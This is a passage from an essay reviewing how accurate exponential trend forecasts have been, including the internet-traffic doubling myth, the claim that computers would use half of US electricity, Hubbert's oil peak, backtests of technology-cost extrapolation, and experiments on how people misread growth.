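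The claim may have been true briefly. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says that traffic perhaps doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, then every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. People kept extrapolating from the brief burst for years after it ended. They could do so because public data stopped when the US government's research network, NSFNET, closed in 1995 and the private companies that took over its role would not release their figures. According to CAIDA, reliable growth figures took five years to appear.

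UUNet, a network operator owned by WorldCom, may also have mistaken its own growth for the whole internet's. Odlyzko associated the claim with two UUNet executives, and in 2010 he asked a mailing list of network engineers what they remembered. Min (2010) quotes a message from Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNet. She recalled hearing one of the executives, Mike O'Dell, present the figure, but she objected that UUNet's traffic had never been the same as the internet's. These recollections came a decade later, so they are weak evidence of exactly how the claim began.

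A doubter could have tested the claim with arithmetic, even without traffic data. CAIDA points out that doubling every 90 days for six years multiplies traffic by about 16 million. Even 500 million people using fast connections day and night would have struggled to produce that much traffic, and most users at the time had slow modems and were online for about an hour a day.

According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, rapid growth in internet traffic, and the belief that it was growing even faster, set off a surge of research and investment in telecommunications. Companies laid far more optical fibre than the traffic required, and the crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. It's hard to say how much of this excess was due to the 100-day figure. Nobody built 2,000 times the capacity, and investors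 were also investing heavily in many internet businesses whose plans didn't depend on traffic statistics. But an investor who believed the figure had little reason to worry about spare fibre, since at that rate even a tenfold excess would fill up within a year.

Coffman and Odlyzko also extrapolated, expecting traffic to keep doubling yearly for the rest of the decade, which would bring demand roughly into line with supply after a few years. The investors were right that the internet would grow enormously and need a lot of fibre, but they were wrong about the rate, and a company that has borrowed to build can go bankrupt while it waits for customers.

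### Computers taking half of US electricity

On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills (reprinted in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). The article claimed that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes the central calculation, according to which at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of US electricity. Adding other computers and the factories that made them brought the estimate to 13%. Huber and Mills thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would take half the electricity supply within ten years.

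This forecast hardly counts as a trend extrapolation, because it was not based on a measured series. It combined an estimate for a single year with an assumption about growth. The estimate of 290 billion kilowatt-hours for 100 million devices looks odd, because it works out to 2,900 kilowatt-hours per device, or 330 watts drawn continuously for a year.

Jonathan Koomey, who later criticised the IEA's flat solar projections, and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's figures. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) replaced his assumptions with measured data where possible. They found that Mills had overestimated some uses more than tenfold, and cut his total for the internet by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Which machines count as part of "the internet" is partly arbitrary, since offices would own computers anyway,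 but no sensible definition explains an eightfold difference.

Most of the error in the forecast came from the starting figure. To go from 13% to 50% in ten years, the share has to grow by 14% a year, which was not absurd for a new technology. At that rate, the corrected 1% for the internet would have reached about 4%. NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, cites an estimate that data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. That estimate excludes computers in homes and offices, but they would have had to use more than twenty times as much as the data centres for the total to reach half of the country's electricity.

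The refutation came within seven months but didn't end the matter. In September 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* ran *Got a Computer?* (Mills and Huber 2000), which again argued that the digital economy depended on big power stations. Its examples were real, such as the 13 megawatts drawn by the software company Oracle's campus, but a few large sites are weak evidence of the national total. Koomey says in *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die* that many important people were misled. He is a party to the dispute and also co-wrote the review of energy forecasts, so both cases rely heavily on his work. Evidence is lacking that anyone built a power station because of the article. It succeeded mainly at the first two steps of reception, being noticed and being believed.

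Mills still had defenders ten years later. Lewis (2009) asks in the title of *Mark Mills* whether he was a "prophet in his own time", and the growth of AI data centres has since revived the subject. But Mills's forecast of half of the grid by about 2009 was wrong by a wide margin, and a later rise in demand doesn't change that because the forecast gave a date.

### Hubbert's oil peak

In March 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at the oil company Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production would soon peak and then decline (Hubbert, 1956, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*). He reasoned that the country had a fixed amount of recoverable oil, so production must start at zero, rise and eventually return to zero, and the area under the curve of production over time must equal that amount. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, production peaks when about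 half the oil has been extracted.

Hubbert thus estimated when exponential growth would stop, which people who doubt such growth usually don't do. His estimate depended on total recoverable oil. With 150 billion barrels, he put the peak around 1965, and with 200 billion, around 1970. The US Geological Survey, under the influence of Vincent McKelvey, who became its director in 1971, thought the total might be as high as 590 billion barrels. By Hubbert's reasoning, that would put the peak decades later. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes a conflict between the two men that lasted from the 1960s into the 1970s.

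US oil production peaked in 1970 at a little over 3 billion barrels a year, close to what Hubbert had forecast. Hubbert became famous, and the official geologists looked foolish. In 1977 the new Carter administration, which wanted Americans to save energy, removed McKelvey from his post.

Hubbert had also used his curve to forecast that world oil production would peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. World output in 2000 was roughly double that and was still rising in the late 2010s. His success with the United States nevertheless persuaded many people that a world peak was close, and "peak oil" became a popular movement. Then American companies learned to extract oil from shale, a dense rock, by drilling sideways through it and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. MarineLink reported that combined US production of crude oil, gas and condensates was about to pass its 1972 record,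 contrary to Hubbert's forecast. Crude oil alone passed its 1970 record in 2018.

AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, from an association of petroleum geologists, defends Hubbert's forecast on the grounds that it assumed the technology and rate of discovery of the 1950s. The IEA defends its scenarios in a similar way. This defence works for Hubbert, whose forecast for the United States held for about forty years, but less well for his followers, who treated the total amount of recoverable oil as fixed by nature. That amount depends on the price of oil and on how well companies can extract it. McKelvey was right that it could grow, although he was wrong about the date of the peak.

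Before 1970, government geologists could reasonably doubt Hubbert because nobody could directly measure the total amount of recoverable oil. After 1970, people had reason to believe him about the United States but much less reason to believe him about the world, since one successful forecast for a heavily explored country is weak evidence about regions where companies had drilled far fewer wells.

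### Interests, data and grounds for doubt

| Forecast | Who stood to gain from it | State of the data | Best reason to doubt it at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity demand grows 7% a year | Reactor makers, electricity companies | Long and accurate | Prices rising from 1970, slower growth from 1973 |
| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | Network operators and their investors | Almost none public after 1995 | Estimate of yearly doubling, published in 1998 |
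| Computers take half of US electricity | Coal and power companies | One inflated estimate | Corrected estimate in December 1999 |
| Oil production peaks and declines | Supporters of nuclear power | Good for production, poor for the total | New technology could enlarge the total |

The three forecasts of growth all suited someone with a product to sell. Craig and colleagues say that the US Atomic Energy Commission designed a 1962 forecast of electricity demand to sell nuclear power plants. WorldCom sold network capacity. Lovins's institute says in its online introduction to *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* that Huber and Mills prepared their paper for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by the coal-centred Western Fuels Association. Lovins was their opponent, but the group's funding is a fact that readers can check.

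Interests can't be the whole explanation, however. Economists with no financial stake in reactors also overestimated energy use, and Hubbert's employer had no obvious reason to welcome a forecast that its American wells would decline. The solar lobby stood to benefit from forecasts of rapid growth, but its forecasts were still too low. Coffman and Odlyzko worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, and their lower estimate was right.

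Interests probably had more effect on who checked the numbers and who paid for mistakes. The network operators kept their traffic data to themselves. When reactors were cancelled, regulators most often spread the cost over ten years. The EIA calculated that under this arrangement investors bore only about a third of the cost, and customers and taxpayers paid the rest. It concluded that the people who planned the plants were largely not the ones who paid for them. Planners in that position have less reason to question a generous forecast. The companies did suffer, though, and by 1981 their shares sold on average for 70% of book value.

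Suppliers stood to gain from construction based on the growth forecasts, but acting on a forecast of warming meant burning less of the fuel they sold. That may help explain why power companies ordered reactors within a few years, while the carbon dioxide forecast went no further than government reports for eighteen years. It doesn't explain why scientists doubted Callendar, since he was forecasting a pleasant change and nobody was proposing to restrict fuel.

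In these cases, reception did not follow the quality of the evidence. The claims about internet traffic and computers had the worst data but spread easily, while Keeling's measurements, among the best in the earth sciences, led to no cuts in fuel use. Evidence seems to matter more to specialists who publish objections and answer them than to investors and commentators who repeat a striking number.

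Good data didn't prevent the error either. The electricity series was longer and steadier than anything Callendar had, and Lafond and colleagues' formula for forecast errors would have produced a narrow range around 7% growth, because it assumes that the underlying rate never shifts. Gadgil told Berkeley Lab that trend projections "discourage searches for underlying driving forces". In 1972 forecasters needed to know whether electricity would keep getting cheaper, which they couldn't have learned from another decade of demand figures.

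Critics could object in every case that nothing grows forever. That objection was right about electricity in 1973, but someone who applied it to solar power in 2005 would have been wrong for the next twenty years. The critics who did best used more specific evidence: a count of homes with air conditioners, an estimate of actual traffic, or a corrected figure for how much electricity computers use. Hubbert was specific too, and his oil figure for the United States held up well until companies learned to drill shale.

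## Backtests: how accurate extrapolations have been

Backtests score forecasts for every series in a database, so their results depend less on which technologies someone chooses to study. Someone who had studied only solar power would probably trust extrapolations, unlike someone who had studied only US reactor orders. Most backtests use forecasts of technology costs, because researchers can find comparable cost data for many products.

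### Extending by time or by production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting cost. It used yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years.

| What the rule says cost depends on | How well it forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Time (constant percentage fall each year, or Moore's law) | Close to the best, slightly worse at long range |
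| Cumulative production (the experience curve, or Wright's law) | Best overall, by a small margin |
| Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to the experience curve |
| Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Cumulative and current production | Worse at long range |
| Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

The error was the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. Forecasting twice the true cost therefore counted the same as forecasting half of it, whether the product was a cheap chemical or an expensive machine. The square root of the error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead, so the error grew faster at longer horizons. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems, and expected to be wrong by a factor of about two for 2020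 and about five for 2030.

Forecast errors differed roughly ten times as much between technologies as between rules, and beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The two leading rules nearly tied because they give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it roughly did in almost every case. Lafond and colleagues later found that when one of these rules forecasts too high, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two rules is therefore little extra evidence that a forecast is accurate.

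Production grew exponentially in almost every case in the database. Researchers would need many exceptions to tell the two rules apart and so settle whether subsidies lower costs.

The rules may also agree less outside individual products. *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) fitted them to data on 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017. The rule based on current output implied that technological knowledge would double in just over five years, while under Wright's law slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years. Because the rules were fitted to past data, the results don't show which would have forecast better.

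### How large an error to expect

A planner needs to know how much the actual cost might differ from the forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond derive and test the error formula that Lafond and colleagues also use.

The usual way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which assumes that cost returns to the line after a disturbance. Farmer and Lafond instead treat log cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the last one ended:

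y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if cost is falling) and n is the shock, with standard deviation K. If a shortage raises the price by 20%, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the average of the last m yearly changes, multiply it by τ and add the result to today's log cost. The forecast can then be wrong for two reasons:

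- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K², and together they contribute K²τ.
- **A mistaken rate.** An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the rate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this contributes K²τ²/m.

Adding the two sources of error gives K² × (τ + τ²/m). When τ, the number of steps ahead being forecast, exceeds m, the number of past changes used to estimate the rate, the error in that rate becomes the larger source.

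Suppose that a technology's log cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year (about 9.5%) over 15 yearly changes, with K equal to 0.15, and that someone wants a forecast for ten years ahead:

variance = 0.15² × (10 + 10²/15) = 0.375

standard deviation = √0.375 = 0.61

central forecast = e^(−0.10 × 10) = 0.37

The central forecast is 37% of today's cost. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 20% to 68% of today's cost (e^(−1.61) to e^(−0.39)). Even if the model is right, the actual cost will fall outside this range about a third of the time.

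Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible past year, using only the five most recent changes each time, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

They attribute the excess to persistent shocks: a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. They added a persistence parameter to the model, with the same value for every technology, and found that 0.63 matched the observed errors. In the example, this raises the variance from 0.375 to about 0.67 and widens the band to between 16% and 83% of today's cost. The chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does today rises from about 5% to about 11%.

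Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 to match the errors they were trying to explain, so it needs some caution. Averaging their estimates of persistence from the individual series gave only 0.25, which they tested and rejected as too low to account for the errors. Some of the excess error may therefore have another cause, such as changes in the underlying rates. Still, a single value fitted the errors at nearly all 20 forecast lengths, which tuning could not have guaranteed.

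Their forecasts also improved as they used more history, from four past changes up to sixteen. If rates of improvement had shifted often, adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. For technology costs, a long record has usually been a better guide than a short recent one.

Forecasts of fast trends have much wider errors than forecasts of slow ones. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with a K of 0.02, while the log cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year, with a K of 0.83. Across the 53 technologies, K rises roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement. Forecasters can therefore be about as confident about the direction of a fast trend as a slow one, but much less confident about the level it will reach.

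Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.20. The range is very wide, but the forecast still conflicts with the view that the price had stopped falling, because it gives only about a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

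*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a similar test by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014, then forecast the next four years. All the actual values fell within the predicted ranges. The test was fairly easy, because it used 44 years of data to forecast only four, and ranges that contain every actual value may be too wide. The review also describes a case in which a model borrowed from ecology forecast better than either Moore's law or an S-curve. In that model, technologies affect one another's growth as species do. Simple extrapolation may therefore be a good benchmark but not the best available method.

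### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Even a fairly inaccurate extrapolation is worth using if the alternatives are worse. The usual alternative is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to give estimates and say how uncertain they are.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. It used expert forecasts from various past years and extrapolations generated from the same period with Moore's and Wright's laws. The extrapolations' ranges contained the actual costs more often, and their middle estimates were closer, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies.

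Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that government policies, along with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. Solar module costs, for example, had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, but the cost of complete solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. CMCC, a research institute involved in the study, says in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that decisions based on such forecasts may overestimate the cost of limiting climate change.

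The energy results don't show that extrapolations are too cautious in general. Six energy technologies in one period are not six independent tests, since the same policies can make several of them cheaper at once. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years, and at longer range progress was slightly slower than forecast. Adjusting every extrapolation to predict faster progress because of the energy results would probably make forecasts for other technologies worse.

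When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews have found many past expert forecasts seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside the stated range. Officials may well find the less accurate forecast easier to accept, because a narrow range looks more useful to them.

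Evidence from outside energy supports the same conclusion, though the scoring is less precise. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. One of the researchers, Carie Mullins, had prepared a related study for the US Defense Department in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that quantitative trend methods in that study were better than opinion at predicting when something would happen.

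Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, which is evidence against the idea that technology forecasts are generally too bold or too timid. But the researchers often had to interpret vague forecasts before scoring them, especially those from government documents. For example, readers could disagree about whether a prediction that a technology will "mature" in the coming decades came true.

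In Fye and colleagues' data, forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the data don't show why. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar advantage in a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by the end of the century, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. A plausible explanation is that computing had unusually long and steady trends in cost and performance, so forecasters could estimate when a product would become affordable.

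By contrast, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined the "breakthrough technologies" that editors of the magazine *MIT Technology Review* chose after consulting experts. Of the 40 they picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, Funk could estimate the market size for 33. Only four of those had yearly sales above $10 billion, based mostly on 2015 figures. Eight technologies the magazine missed also passed that level, including smartphones, at $400 billion. Funk blames the editors' emphasis on scientific advances, which made them overlook products made possible by improvements in existing components.

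The result depends partly on when Funk did the scoring. Natural language processing, one of the 2001 picks, had sales of only $1–5 billion at the time of scoring, but the field later produced AI chatbots. An editor looking for surprising technologies also has a different goal from a forecaster trying to be right as often as possible. Even so, the eight large omissions suggest that asking leading researchers is an unreliable way to predict which technologies will matter.

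### Assumption drag

Older evidence seems to contradict the finding that method matters. In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's core assumptions affected its accuracy more than its method did. For example, a forecaster who assumes that electricity will keep getting cheaper will expect high demand, whether they extend a simple trend line or use a complex model.

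Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping an assumption after it no longer fits the data. The US electricity forecasts after 1974 are a clear example, and so are the IEA's solar outlooks, in which the agency repeatedly assumed that yearly installations would stay level.

More elaborate models don't solve this problem. Ascher's later article *The Forecasting Potential of Complex Models* (1981) calls their accuracy on economic and energy trends "undistinguished", but credits them with showing how the parts of a system affect one another. An energy model can contain hundreds of assumptions, and Craig and colleagues warn that deeply buried ones may drive the results in ways that are hard to understand. An assumed cost floor inside a large model is much harder for a critic to find and challenge than the single assumption behind a trend line, so the model may seem more reliable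 than it is.

The two findings are fairly consistent. A simple extrapolation mainly assumes that the average rate of change will continue, and the forecaster recalculates that rate whenever new data arrive. This leaves fewer opportunities to hold on to an outdated belief, which may be one reason trend methods have tended to be more accurate than opinion.

But extrapolation can also suffer from assumption drag. Growth in US electricity demand fell from 7.1% to 2.6% a year. At the end of 1977, a forecaster who averaged the last 15 yearly changes would have included ten years at the old rate and five at the new one, and so forecast growth of about 5.6%, more than twice the new rate. Averaging only the last five changes would have given the right answer. However, Farmer and Lafond's tests show that in normal times, five changes give a much less accurate forecast than fifteen. A forecaster can't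 tell from the series alone whether a recent slowdown is permanent or a run of unusual years.

### Technologies missing from the tests

Nagy and colleagues used every data set they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures. This requirement excluded any product that companies abandoned after four years, however impressive its early progress.

Farmer and Lafond added a second filter, which removed 13 of their 66 initial technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 included nuclear electricity (which became more expensive), crude oil and maize. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to remove. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten might have passed the filter at the halfway point and failed it at the end. The published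 errors therefore probably understate the risk of extrapolating from a promising start. The results barely changed when Farmer and Lafond removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that doesn't test for this bias, because all of them had already passed the filter.

The data may also contain too few sudden changes. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of those series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop around that year, just before the oil embargo that ruined the electricity forecasts. The remaining series do include some clear changes of trend, and Farmer and Lafond argue that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their conclusion is fair for this sample but is less informative about periods in which one event changes many trends at once.

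Craig and colleagues explain why no backtest can fully solve this problem. Researchers can validate a forecasting model only if the system keeps the same structure over time and under conditions the model leaves out. Satellite orbits meet this requirement, but energy use doesn't, because people invent new technologies and change their behaviour, possibly in response to the forecast itself. Even a long, smooth record shows only that the forces behind a trend have been stable so far.

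Even an accurate cost forecast leaves out much of what governments want to know. A forecast of television costs doesn't cover picture quality, which improved enormously, or how many people will buy a television and how it will affect them. The dispute over the IEA's outlooks was mainly about how much solar power the world would build, and Farmer and Lafond said in 2015 that they still hoped to develop a comparable method for forecasting production. Way and colleagues used cost methods backtested on more than 50 technologies, but had to assume how quickly the world would install each technology. None of these databases includes sea level, carbon dioxide or anything like an AI time horizon, so the error formula may not be accurate for those series.

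## Experiments: how people read growth curves and forecasts

Psychologists suggest that people are slow to accept growth forecasts because they underestimate steady percentage growth. Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias, and have studied it since the 1970s by showing people a few numbers or a curve and asking what comes next.

### Underestimating steady growth

In the classic experiments, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue rising series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives an example of the task. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 from 1971 to 1975, and the reader has to guess its value in 1980. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is 22,026.

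Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the guesses well. If the series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it for n years as if the rule were:

guess = last value × (α × e^(βb))^n

Someone with no bias has α and β both equal to 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was 1 or slightly more. In the example b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 would guess about 400 for 1980, less than the 613 they would get by adding the last yearly increase of 93 five times.

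Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people did not extrapolate exponential growth better when they were given a longer series. This casts some doubt on the idea that people will accept a trend once the record is long enough. A long record improves a calculated forecast, but it may not help a reader who judges the forecast by eye.

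This research became useful in practice during the COVID-19 pandemic. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the country's schools and most of its shops were closed. None of the students was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and had to answer questions about it without a calculator.

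Each student got one of four versions of the same growth problem. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Half had to say how many cases there would be in 30 days (about a million), and the other half how long the country would take to reach a million cases (30 days).

| Version | Share who underestimated the growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
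| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate, asked for cases | 90% | 15,000 cases | About 1 million |
| Doubling time, asked for cases | 67% | 256,000 cases | About 1 million |
| Growth rate, asked for time | 42% | 30 days | 30 days |
| Doubling time, asked for time | 21% | 30 days | 30 days |

Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day for 30 days gives about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 is much closer to this linear estimate than to the correct answer.

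Giving people the doubling time probably helps because it makes the arithmetic easier. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days, which multiplies them by about a thousand, and many people can work that out in their heads. The improvement from asking about time is harder to interpret. The correct answer was a round number, so a student who guessed "about a month" would have scored as unbiased. But the median answers were also close when the correct answer was 80 days, for a disease growing at 9% a day, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

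Schonger and Sele also asked the students to estimate how many cases would be prevented in 30 days if hand-washing and distancing cut daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who read growth rates and 82,000 among those who read doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a later analysis of the same data, reports that these estimates were even further off than the students' own estimates of fast and slow growth implied. Governments mostly face this harder kind of question, because a policy usually changes a growth rate rather than stopping growth.

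Knowing about the bias did little to protect people from it. In the two groups that estimated case numbers, 83% and 91% of the students thought that most other participants had guessed too low. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell people arithmetic help with growth problems. The amount people would pay was hardly related to how much the help improved their answers.

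People extrapolate falling series better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Dutch students series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the value five years later is 3. About a quarter of those who guessed a final value were correct by the statistical standard, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The task is easier because the answer must lie between 403 and zero. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested using falling series in public communication, for example by reporting how much petrol a dollar buys instead of what petrol costs. The cost of solar power is also a falling series, yet the modellers whose projections Way and colleagues collected underestimated its fall. Those modellers had computers, so their error probably did not come from misreading a curve.

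Exponential growth bias can also make people too credulous. Someone told that internet traffic doubles every 90 days may accept that rate because they don't realize how much traffic it implies within a few years. The bias directly affects beliefs about the level a growth rate leads to, and only indirectly affects beliefs about the rate itself.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

Logarithmic charts may help people extrapolate exponential growth, because they show it as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extrapolate scatterplots and found that they continued straight trends precisely and with little bias. For the same reason, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* proposed that logarithmic charts would help people grasp an epidemic.

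Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on this. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the answer depended on the task. They showed 95 students in Vilnius invented COVID-19 figures for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. About half the students were studying computer science and half foreign languages. Each student saw either a linear scale or a logarithmic one.

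| Question | Correct on linear scale | Correct on logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| Did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic grow? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases follow Spain's path or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic scale made the chart much harder to read but made the trend easier to recognise. On the first question, many students read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it stood for about 300. When asked to forecast a number, students with the linear scale guessed too low and those with the logarithmic scale guessed too high.

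The computer science students did no better than the language students at first. Both groups improved after a short lesson, and the computer science students improved more. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite a study in which professional ecologists read graphs more accurately on linear axes. Ministers and their scientific advisers may therefore misread a logarithmic chart. Printing the forecast values beside the line would prevent many of these errors.

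### When it makes sense to expect less

Participants in these growth experiments knew the growth rate, or had to assume that nothing would interrupt it, so each question had a right answer. Real forecasters don't know whether a trend will continue. People in that position tend to forecast less change than the series shows, placing their estimates below rising trends and above falling ones, which psychologists call trend damping.

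*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) gives three possible explanations for why people forecast less growth than a trend implies. People might start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. They might pull each forecast towards the average of the series in the experiment. Or they might have learned from life that growth usually slows.

In Harvey and Reimers's first experiment, which produced 793 sets of responses, people saw charts of a company's sales over 50 periods and clicked where they expected the next eight values to fall. Some series were speeding up, some were straight and some were already slowing. For slowing series, and for those with shallow slopes, people forecast *more* change than the series implied, an error that someone who always adjusts too little can't make. The other series in the experiment did influence the forecasts, but in a later experiment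 even people who saw only one series damped its trend. That left the third explanation, that people expect growth of a typical kind and pull unusually steep trends down towards it and unusually shallow ones up.

The argument works by elimination, so it holds only if there is no fourth explanation. Harvey and Reimers didn't measure what trends their participants had met in daily life. But there is independent evidence that expecting a slowdown often makes forecasts more accurate. Harvey and Reimers cite comparisons on 1,001 real series from one competition between forecasting methods and 3,003 from another. In both, damping the trend improved statistical forecasts at longer range.

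In a damped forecast, each step is the previous step multiplied by a fixed factor below 1. If sales have been rising by 10 a year and the factor is 0.9, the forecast adds 9 next year, 8.1 the year after and so on. Over ten years it adds about 59, compared with 100 for the undamped trend.

This is a good defence of cautious forecasters in general, but a weaker one for the trends that matter most here. The competition series were mostly business and economic data, whose growth may slow sooner than a young technology's. Farmer and Lafond's undamped forecasts of technology costs, for instance, showed little bias. The amount of damping also matters. Expecting solar installations to grow more slowly was sensible, but the IEA often projected almost no further growth, which corresponds to a damping factor near zero.

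### Trust in statistical forecasts

Many people have to decide whether to rely on someone else's forecast without making their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this choice in five experiments. One task was to predict how well business students would do, given their application data. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a person, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's.

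People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They abandoned the model over mistakes they forgave in a person. This may affect trend extrapolations more than most forecasts, because they give exact figures for exact dates, which makes their errors easier to see than those in an expert's vague prediction.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem to report the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. If someone first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 150, they have given the advice a weight of one half. Across several tasks, including guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs, lay people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

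The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Lay people seem to trust a statistical forecast until they see it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also gave the task to people who worked in US national security and made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. They discounted advice from other people about as much as the algorithm's, which looks more like confidence in their own judgement than prejudice against statistics.

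Readers also look for trends in the forecasts themselves. In *Forecasting forecasts*, Hohle and Teigen (2015) found that when experts revise a probability, such as the chance of an El Niño, people tend to expect the next revision to go in the same direction. If forecasters used all the available evidence each time, a past revision should not help predict the next one. But the IEA kept raising its renewables forecasts, so a reader who expected further increases would have been right.

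### Does a corrected forecast change anyone's mind about policy?

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies run with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

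In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that people often wrongly imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. This group gave more accurate estimates and supported social distancing more strongly than the control group. The difference could have come from the warning about the bias or from the doubling time, since the control group got neither.

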